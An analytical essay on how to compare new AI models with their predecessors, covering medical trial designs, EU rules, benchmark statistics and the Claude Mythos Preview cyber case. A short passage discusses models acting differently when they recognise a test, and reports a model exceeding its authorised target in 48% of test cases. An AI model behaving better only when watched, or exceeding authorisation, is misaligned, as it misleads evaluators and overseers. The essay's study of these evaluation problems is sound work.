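If the groups score 10%, 30% and 30%, the trial can evidently detect when a model helps, and the new model looks no more helpful than the old one, though the confidence interval still has to exclude the margin. If all three score 10%, either no model helps or the trial is insensitive, and the developer shouldn't claim to have shown that the release adds no risk.

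The search group can be much smaller than the two model groups, because it differs more from them than they do from each other. With 354 people in each model group, 60 with search alone would be plenty, for a total of 768. This is still a very large trial, but the search group adds less than a tenth to its size, and leaving it out would make a reassuring result much harder to interpret.

Another medical design, the add-on trial, fits marginal risk even better. Every patient gets the standard treatment, and a randomly chosen group also gets the new drug. For AI, everyone would keep the predecessor and a random half would also get the new model. This is closer to what happens after a release if the old model stays available, since people can use whichever suits them or combine the two. Two models can have the same success rate while helping different people. If each helps 30% of people succeed,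 and the two sets overlap only by chance, someone able to try both has a 51% chance of succeeding. A trial that gives each person only one model would show no difference between the models.

### How standards slip

In a chain of non-inferiority trials, each new drug may be slightly worse than the last, a problem statisticians call biocreep. Reteplase could lose at most 1.05 points of the 2.1-point benefit. Suppose another drug were then tested against reteplase with the same margin, and both drugs lost as much as allowed. The second drug would have no benefit left, even though the margin in each trial was set to preserve half of it.

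This worst case is unlikely, because a drug that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. But a drug that is worse by half the margin passes about 29% of the time, if the trial has 80% power to pass an equally good drug, so some slippage is likely with enough candidates. The main protection is to keep using placebo as the reference point. The FDA wants the active comparator to be a drug with a well-defined effect, most obviously one that has itself been tested against placebo. A drug that reached the market only through a non-inferiority trial would be a poor choice. For a series of AI models, a fixed baseline without modern AI offers the same protection.

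US regulation of medical devices allows longer chains. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This often requires no clinical trial, and the older device may have reached the market in the same way. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of one all-metal hip implant, which its manufacturer recalled in 2010, through 95 devices and more than five decades.

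The evidence from recalls is suggestive. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen reported in 2011 that 80 of the 113 most serious device recalls in the US between 2005 and 2009 (71%) involved devices from the 510(k) route, but this doesn't show that those devices are more likely to fail, because far more devices take that route than the stricter one. A more informative 2023 study by Kadakia and colleagues found that devices based on an earlier device with a recall of the most serious kind were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves as similar devices without that history. This is what one would expect if faults pass from one device to the next, though some of it may reflect designs that are difficult to make safe.

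A developer that justifies each model by its resemblance to the last runs the same risk.

### Europe's rule on similarly safe models

EU regulation now includes a rule of this kind for AI, in the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it has confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply.

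A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The conditions are in the code's safety chapter, which appears in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, the new model's scores are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
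3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the developer of a model that qualifies need not publish a summary of its report on the model, or update that report every six months as it otherwise would for its most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that the developer need not hire independent evaluators. Siméon Campos gives an example in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. If Anthropic trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together and showed that Opus, the largest, was safe, it would have very little to do for the other two, provided they had similar safeguards.

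This is a non-inferiority rule with a comparator, a one-sided test and a margin, but the code gives no number for the margin and does not explain how to apply it. Suppose the reference model scores 50 on a benchmark, the new model scores 54, and the uncertainty in the difference is 5 points either way. A developer might argue that the scores are equal within the margin of error. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points, the model would fail because the upper limit of the difference would be 9 points. The developer's reading makes it easier to pass with a noisier benchmark, which is the opposite of how a non-inferiority test works.

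The code partly guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. Regulators would do better to require an upper confidence limit below a stated number. This is feasible because a model can answer thousands of questions quickly, which makes large samples much easier to get than in studies with people. The benchmarks would also need assay sensitivity, because similar scores prove little if both models score near the maximum.

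The code handles chains of comparisons better than the American device rules do. A reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled another would apparently not qualify as the next reference. The exception for older models resembles the American rule that let devices already on sale in 1976 serve as comparators. The exception should matter less for the most capable models, since most of them would score higher than a model from mid-2025.

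If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped for the model that relied on the reference. Six months is a long time, given how often developers release new models.

### Reusing data from the last trial

Medical AI also has the problem of frequent new versions. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE that avoids starting each trial from scratch. BRIDGE applies to models that classify patients as high-risk or not, so that doctors can offer the high-risk patients an extra scan or treatment.

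Suppose an earlier trial used an old model to find high-risk women, then randomly gave some of them an extra MRI scan. A new model will classify many of the same women as high-risk. For them the new model leads to the same decision, so their results from the earlier trial still count. Researchers need to recruit new participants mainly for the group that only the new model identifies. If the two trials would otherwise be the same size and the models pick out equally many people, the number of new participants is

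N × (1 − c),

where N is the size of a trial without reuse and c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also identified.

Nercessian and colleagues simulated such a trial for breast cancer screening. It would normally need 20,392 participants. The models agreed on 46.6% of the new model's high-risk group, so 9,503 records could come from the earlier trial, which would cut recruitment by the same proportion and save about $2.85 million in scans. The simulation assumes the earlier trial had finished and its results still applied. Agreement between real pairs of models for cancer, heart disease and sepsis ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%, and was lowest when the old model predicted something different from the new one.

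The method also depends on a form of the constancy assumption, which requires the patients, treatments and measurements to be comparable in both trials. If more high-risk women now take a preventive drug, for example, fewer of them will develop cancer than in the earlier trial, and a comparison with the old records will be misleading.

The design doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. A screening model affects a patient only through a yes-or-no decision, so two models that make the same decision have the same effect. A chatbot affects its user through hours of conversation, so two chatbots will hardly ever give the same advice throughout. The idea could suit safety classifiers better, because they also make yes-or-no decisions. If the model behind the classifiers is unchanged, and the old and new classifiers block and allow the same requests from a participant, the earlier result could still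 be valid.

Researchers could also reuse the search-only group from an earlier uplift trial. They would need to recruit fewer participants, but changes in search engines and users between trials would again affect the comparison. Adding a smaller, new search-only group would at least show whether the success rate had shifted.

### Where the analogy breaks

Kelly and colleagues note that many trial guidelines assume that the treatment stays the same, but AI models often change. Nercessian and colleagues expect that, even in medicine, an updated model may be ready before its predecessor's trial has finished.

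Drug regulators can solve the timing problem by keeping a drug off the market until its trials are complete, but nobody imposes a comparable wait on most AI models.

The other difference is that attackers adapt deliberately. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but attackers can look for a weakness in a model's safeguards and tell others about it. Suppose the safeguards hold the success rate to 10% during a trial, no better than search, and a month later somebody publishes a way around them. The rate may then rise to 40% for everyone who reads it. The trial's result was correct for the model as people could use it at the time, but it no longer applies.

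For full assessments, the EU code requires developers to test dangerous capabilities with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers could bring, and to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. A non-inferiority trial could follow the same approach by testing the models with and without safeguards. The result without them would show how much protection the developer stands to lose if the safeguards fail.

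Attackers also choose their own tools, whereas a trial assigns tools to participants and measures the average effect. If a new model gives no extra help to 99% of participants but makes the remaining 1% three times as likely to succeed, the average will barely change and the model may pass even with a strict margin. A doctor can warn such a small group of patients not to take a drug, but the attackers whom a model helps most are also the most likely to seek it out.

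## Testing two models under equal conditions

Developers mostly compare models using automated tests, in which a model works through a set of tasks alone and software marks the results. These tests are far cheaper and quicker than trials with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that usually takes at least a week or two. In September a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one demanding test cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

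Automated tests are also easy to repeat, and testers can give them to an old model as readily as to a new one. Both models attempt each task, much as each expert in a crossover trial works under both conditions, but nothing carries over from one model's attempt to the other's.

Drug researchers can make a new drug look better by giving the control group too low a dose of the old one. Evaluators can do the same for a new AI model by eliciting its predecessor's abilities poorly, for example with an older harness or a smaller budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison, because they can suit one model much better than another, just as 10 mg of one drug may do as much as 40 mg of another.

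Small losses from poor settings can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if each of nine settings leaves a model with 95% of its performance, the model keeps only 63% overall. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. They treat the settings as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also cite METR's 2024 finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

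### The same settings, or the best settings for each

Testers can run both models in the same harness with the same budget, which shows what changes if a user swaps one model for the other and keeps everything else the same. They can instead look for the best set-up for each model, which shows how much more a determined user could get from the new one. Both comparisons are fair, but they can give very different results.

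The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the same settings for every model in its main cybersecurity tests. Each model gets a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

To find a good set-up for each model, METR tries out harnesses on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, so it can't tune the harness to the test tasks. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

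Comparing each model at its best is fair only if testers work equally hard on both. A developer might spend months learning how to prompt its new model, then compare it with the score its predecessor got at launch. Part of the apparent gain would come from better prompting, which might have helped the predecessor too. It is better to rerun the predecessor with current methods and report how many set-ups the testers tried for each model.

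For misuse, comparing the models' best performance is usually more relevant, because attackers choose their own tools. Identical settings are better for finding out why a score rose, since only the model changes.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a model must work out how to play and win. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra* that the score reflects how efficiently the model plays compared with a panel of people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The foundation has also tested OpenAI's models with an adapter suited to them.

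EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gives both results for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 70.3% | 7.6 points |
| Adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

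With the adapter, the older model already scored so high that there was almost no room for improvement. A careless comparison of the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would show a gain of 37.3 points, nearly five times the gain when both models use the standard harness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the older of the two models, gives the score as 99.9%. Januschewsky writes that the model before it had scored 7.8% a few months earlier, which suggests a gain of 92 points. If the 7.8% came from the standard harness, the gain on that harness was 55 points, which is still very large.

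The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore too strong. The adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points, but this doesn't show how much it would raise another model's score. Running the previous model with the adapter would show how much the gain depends on the model. If that model scored about 45%, the adapter would help both models about equally. If it scored 10%, most of the gain would depend on having a model able to use the adapter.

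### How the token budget changes the gap

An equal token budget can hide part of the difference between two models. In AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI finds that performance would probably keep improving with more tokens, especially for recent models, which benefit most from larger budgets. It acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token limit in its main tests understates what models can do. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to track progress.

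A predecessor might score 40% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 50% with 100 million, while the new model scores 45% and 75%. The new model would then lead by 5 points on the small budget and 25 on the large one. Reporting only the small-budget scores would make the release look minor to a government worried about well-funded attackers. Reports are more informative when they give scores at several budgets, including the largest that a relevant user could afford.

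Tokens are an imperfect measure of the resources each model uses, because one model may need fewer tokens for the same work or cost more per token. Time and money matter too. OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If Astra had scored higher but taken longer, readers would also need both models' scores for equal amounts of time.

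### Comparing results task by task

Suppose testers give the same 200 tasks to two models. The predecessor solves 100 and the new model solves 116.

| | New model solves it | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor solves it | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Predecessor fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The models had the same result on 156 tasks, so the gain comes entirely from the other 44. If b is the number of tasks that only the new model solves, c the number that only the predecessor solves, and n the number of tasks, then

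gain = (b − c) / n = (30 − 14) / 200 = 8 percentage points,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n ≈ 3.3 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points, so the new model is probably better at tasks like these.

If the developer publishes only the two totals, readers have to treat them as independent samples. The standard error is then

√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 200] ≈ 5.0 points,

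and the interval runs from about −1.7 to 17.7. The same results now look inconclusive. With independent samples, it would take about 460 tasks per model to match the precision of the paired comparison. Pairing helps because models tend to find the same tasks hard.

Overlapping confidence intervals for two models' separate scores can mislead for the same reason, and the relevant interval is the one for the difference between the scores. In the example above, the separate intervals overlap, running from 43% to 57% and from 51% to 65%, yet the paired comparison favours the new model. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's test fails to distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a clearly stronger model released 15 months later, because their intervals overlap substantially. METR's test may well be too noisy, but that overlap alone does not show that it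 fails to distinguish the two models.

Even the paired calculation can understate the margin of error, because many tests contain groups of similar tasks. HCAST, a collection that METR draws on, has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If the 200 tasks were 50 groups of four near-copies, and each model either solved or failed all four in a group, the margin of error would double to about 13 points, and the 8-point gain would no longer be clear.

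Luck also affects individual attempts. METR found that, of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With one attempt each, the weaker of two models could easily score higher on a task with mixed results, so repeated runs are worth the expense.

### Old scores and withdrawn models

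A developer can save money by copying the predecessor's score from an earlier report, but the test may have changed since then. For version 1.1 of its test, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228.

Suppose a model solved 102 of the original 170 tasks, or 60%. If it failed all 15 tasks that were later removed and solves 15 of the 73 new ones, its score falls to 117 out of 228, or 51%, even if the revisions make no difference. If a new model scores 60% on the new version, comparing that with the old model's published score would show no improvement, although the new model is 9 points better on the same tasks.

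Corrections to the analysis can cause the same problem. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Constantin reports revisions to five metrics after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The checkpoint also has to match, since AISI got stronger results from a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview than from the one it tested earlier.

Retesting the predecessor solves most of these problems, but outsiders can't do this once the developer has withdrawn it. If the developer kept the predecessor's result for each task, testers can still make a paired comparison on the tasks that haven't changed. Otherwise, they can run a third model on both versions of the test to estimate how much the changes affect scores. For example, if an open-weight model's score drops from 45% to 37%, the predecessor's old score of 60% might correspond to about 52% on the new version.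 This is a poor substitute for running the predecessor because it assumes that the changes lower both models' scores by the same amount.

Independent testers' records have gaps too. METR skips some releases, and after its May 2026 update it still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A reader looking for an outside comparison may find no results for the obvious predecessor.

### Leaked tasks and models that recognise a test

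If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may remember answers instead of working them out. This usually favours the newer model, because the questions have had longer to spread. Balloccu and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to the models within a year.

In the 200-task example, suppose 25 tasks appeared online after the predecessor's training ended but before the new model's did. Of these, the new model alone solved 10, the predecessor alone solved one, and the two had the same result on the other 14. If testers exclude all 25, the new model alone solved 20 of the remaining tasks and the predecessor alone solved 13. The gain falls from 8 points to 4, with an interval from about −2.4 to 10.4. Testers have to exclude every leaked task, because dropping only the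 10 that favoured the new model would bias the result against it.

Developers can also train a model on tasks similar to those in a test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks in one important range involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which companies were already working on for other reasons. The range contained only 14 tasks, so solving one or two more could noticeably raise a model's result. This training gives the model a real skill, unlike memorising answers, but the skill may not extend to other kinds of work.

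Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. For example, two models might each exceed their instructions in 20% of real tasks, but never when they recognise a test. If the predecessor recognises one test in ten and the new model recognises six in ten, testers will measure rates of 18% and 8%. The new model will look much safer, although the two behave equally badly in real use.

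OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases in a new test, while GPT-6 Astra never did. To judge how much of this difference would carry over to ordinary use, readers would need to know how often each model recognised the test and whether Astra also ran without safeguards.

### Tests that have become too easy

When both models score close to 100%, a test can't show how much better the new one is. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that agents built by Armadin, a security company, surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Armadin's co-founder called those benchmarks "totally saturated". OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, so a successor could gain at most 2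 points on either.

METR uses a measure with no fixed maximum, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β],

where P(t) is the probability of success at a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

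The measure still needs tasks long enough to make the model fail. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon solves a third of eight-hour tasks, and a model with an eight-hour horizon solves half. AISI uses a similar measure for cybersecurity but has only six tasks of eight hours or more. On six eight-hour tasks, the second model would be expected to solve only one more than the first. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks every time, even with the token limit, so AISI can't tell from them how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

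The same problem made METR's estimates for recent models very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's version 1.1, only five had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error as large as the variation between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Systematic errors also matter less when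 comparing models. If all the human times are half what they should be, both models' horizons are halved too, and the ratio between them is still correct.

A correct ratio can still be hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

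### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR replaced this set of tasks with a harder one, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, which require judgement and have no answer that software can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

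Cost is one reason for the difficulty. Automated tests are cheap to run, but those for the strongest models have become expensive to build. Measuring how long humans take on the tasks is expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

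Judgement is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers rate the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was useful to METR's staff and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's graded scale showed a difference between models in evaluation design that a pass-or-fail mark would have hidden by giving them all zero. METR rated every model from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. Ratings like these can distinguish a new model from its predecessor, but there are too few such tasks to measure the size of the difference, and researchers have to read each answer.

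Progress on tasks that software can mark may also overstate progress at work. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal company data to compare the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. For real work, it was about nine minutes at Google DeepMind and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly five and eleven hours. These ratios are rough because the two kinds of task differ in many ways. But Naam found that the gap had about tripled since June, which suggests that newer models have improved faster on the tests than on real work.

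### Published studies of outdated models

Academic studies are a limited source of independent scores for earlier models because many of them test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They could compare the models in 12,668 of these papers with the best public model at the time, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many test results and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

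The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by about 4 points a year. Some researchers had tested older models, and others had chosen a smaller version when the developer already offered a stronger one.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap for the other papers.

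A study of an old model can be accurate about that model, but 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so they don't know whether newer models would have changed any particular result.

Incomplete descriptions make these studies even less useful as baselines. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, reported whether reasoning was switched on. A developer could easily compare a new model that had reasoning and tools with an earlier score from a model that had neither. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that journals would enforce, and want funders to pay for access to current models. For later comparisons, the most important details are the exact model version, date, harness, token budget and reasoning setting. Without them, nobody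 can recreate the original test, even if the old model is still available.

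## What counts as a step change: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

A step change is an improvement clearly larger than the existing trend predicted for the model's release date. A score well above the predecessor's is not enough to show one, since the predecessor may have been released long before or been weak for its date.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index mentioned earlier, finds that the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a model was on the trend, its successor six months later should score 7 points higher. For a gain of g points after t months,

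months ahead of trend = 12g / 14 − t.

A gain of 8 points puts the successor less than a month ahead, which is ordinary, while a gain of 15 points puts it about seven months ahead.

Models also score above and below a steady trend. For 9 June 2026, Epoch's trend line gives a score of 162, and its 90% prediction interval for the next leading model runs from about 159 to 167. To exceed that interval, a model released that day would have had to score 5 points above the line, which is more than four months ahead of the trend.

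Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, almost exactly on the trend. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier, scored 157.7. Opus 4.8 was almost 4 points below the trend, which accounts for most of the nearly 5-point gain between the two models. Without that context, the gain would look like a dramatic leap, since the trend rises by only half a point in 12 days.

A real departure from trend could be a single jump or the start of faster progress, and one model's score isn't enough to tell which. Suppose scores had been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model scores 14 points more than its predecessor after only six months. This could be a single jump of 7 points above the old trend, which then continues, or the trend could have doubled to 28 points a year. The next model, six months later, would score 21 points above the original predecessor in the first case and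 28 in the second.

### Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration"

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the pace of AI progress rather than a single jump. The pace has to double, with AI plausibly causing much of the increase. This means making two years' normal progress in one, which is probably much harder than doubling each researcher's output. Anthropic measures its fastest past rate over at least three model generations, so one unusually good past release doesn't make the threshold harder to reach.

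In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a way to measure its rate of progress. It built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to its older leading models and another to its recent ones, then divided the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models separated the two lines.

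The range is probably so wide because the same lead looks like a larger acceleration when measured over a shorter period. If a model is six months ahead of trend, its developer has made eight months' progress when measured over the last two months, a ratio of 4, but 12 months' progress when measured over the last six, a ratio of 2. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the shorter period in its title. Anthropic also warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

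A single company's trend line can also steepen because the company is catching up with the rest of the industry. On Epoch's public index, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the industry trend in February, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. Between those releases, Anthropic's scores rose by about 22 points a year, about 1.6 times the industry's rate, although the industry as a whole stayed close to its trend.

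Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not caused the speedup. The staff who made the main advances said they did so without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to publish. It adds that any AI help reflected in the slope up to Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier models.

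Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It reached the same overall conclusion for Opus 5 in July.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

The better-known claim about Mythos Preview concerns two hacking skills. One is finding vulnerabilities, which are security flaws in software. The other is writing exploits, which use those flaws to make the software do something it shouldn't.

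Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, described Claude Mythos Preview as a "leap" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the system card called it a "step-change" in both. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

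On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published most of the technical evidence. The main comparisons with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, were these:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known vulnerabilities from descriptions | 66.6% | 83.1% |
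| Firefox: working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Open-source software, one run at each of about 7,000 entry points: less severe crashes | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| The same runs: complete takeovers of a program | 0 | 10 |

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport calls the CyberGym gain solid incremental progress, and the earlier scores support this. Opus 4.5 scored 51% in November 2025, so Opus 4.6 gained about 16 points in 73 days. At the same pace, a model released 61 days after Opus 4.6 would score about 80%, 3 points below Mythos Preview. Two earlier models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a 16-point gain had happened before.

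The gap then shrank to 9.3 points on 16 April, when Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8% after improving its harness settings. The gap may be larger if the new settings would also have helped Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judges that CyberGym was close to saturated anyway.

The Firefox result is much larger, but almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes and ran five attempts from each, in a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without some of Firefox's normal defences. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4% without those two flaws, and argues that this makes Mythos Preview indistinguishable from the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

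That conclusion goes too far. Anthropic reports that even without the two flaws, Mythos Preview did better than the earlier models, and that it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and did so unreliably. But 181 successes that rely mostly on two flaws are much weaker evidence of general skill than successes on 181 different flaws would be.

### The missing comparison

The same critic complains that the system card has no baseline. The complaint is wrong about the benchmarks but fair about the most widely reported claim, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues describe searching the operating system OpenBSD with about a thousand runs of the model, for under $20,000 in total. They found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They do not report a comparable search with Opus 4.6.

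Newport notes that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The increase from 500 to thousands could mean that the new model was much better at finding them, or that Anthropic had searched much more.

The severity of the thousands of flaws is partly extrapolated, since specialists had manually reviewed only 198 reports by the time of the announcement. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This supports the model's ratings, but it doesn't show whether the predecessor would have found the same flaws.

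### Two checkpoints in the British tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the first detailed outside results. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders. The model also failed to finish a second simulation.

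This was a fair comparison with the predecessor, but a gain of six steps in two months doesn't show by itself how unusual the model was. AISI later compared Mythos Preview with the trend in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, substantially exceeded both trends.

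The choice of trend greatly affects how far ahead a model appears. Six months of progress on the February trend would take about ten months on the slower November trend, so after six months a model exactly on the February trend would look about four months ahead of the November one. AISI says it is unclear whether the two new models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Its tasks were also too easy to show how far above the trend the models were.

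AISI's first results came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger, finishing the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. GPT-5.5 finished the first in three of ten, the same as the early checkpoint. Epoch thinks this explains part of the dispute. People who said GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were often right about the early checkpoint, but Anthropic had released the stronger one. They had also relied on nearly saturated tests.

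### Harder tests in May

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure the model's ability. Two such tests appeared over the following weeks, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 22 May.

ExploitGym contains 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software. A model gets two hours to turn each one into a working exploit, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. Including successes through a different vulnerability from the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36. The researchers who built the test told Epoch that perhaps 60% to 70% of the 898 vulnerabilities allow a working exploit at all. If 65% do, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of those and Opus 4.6 on about 3%.

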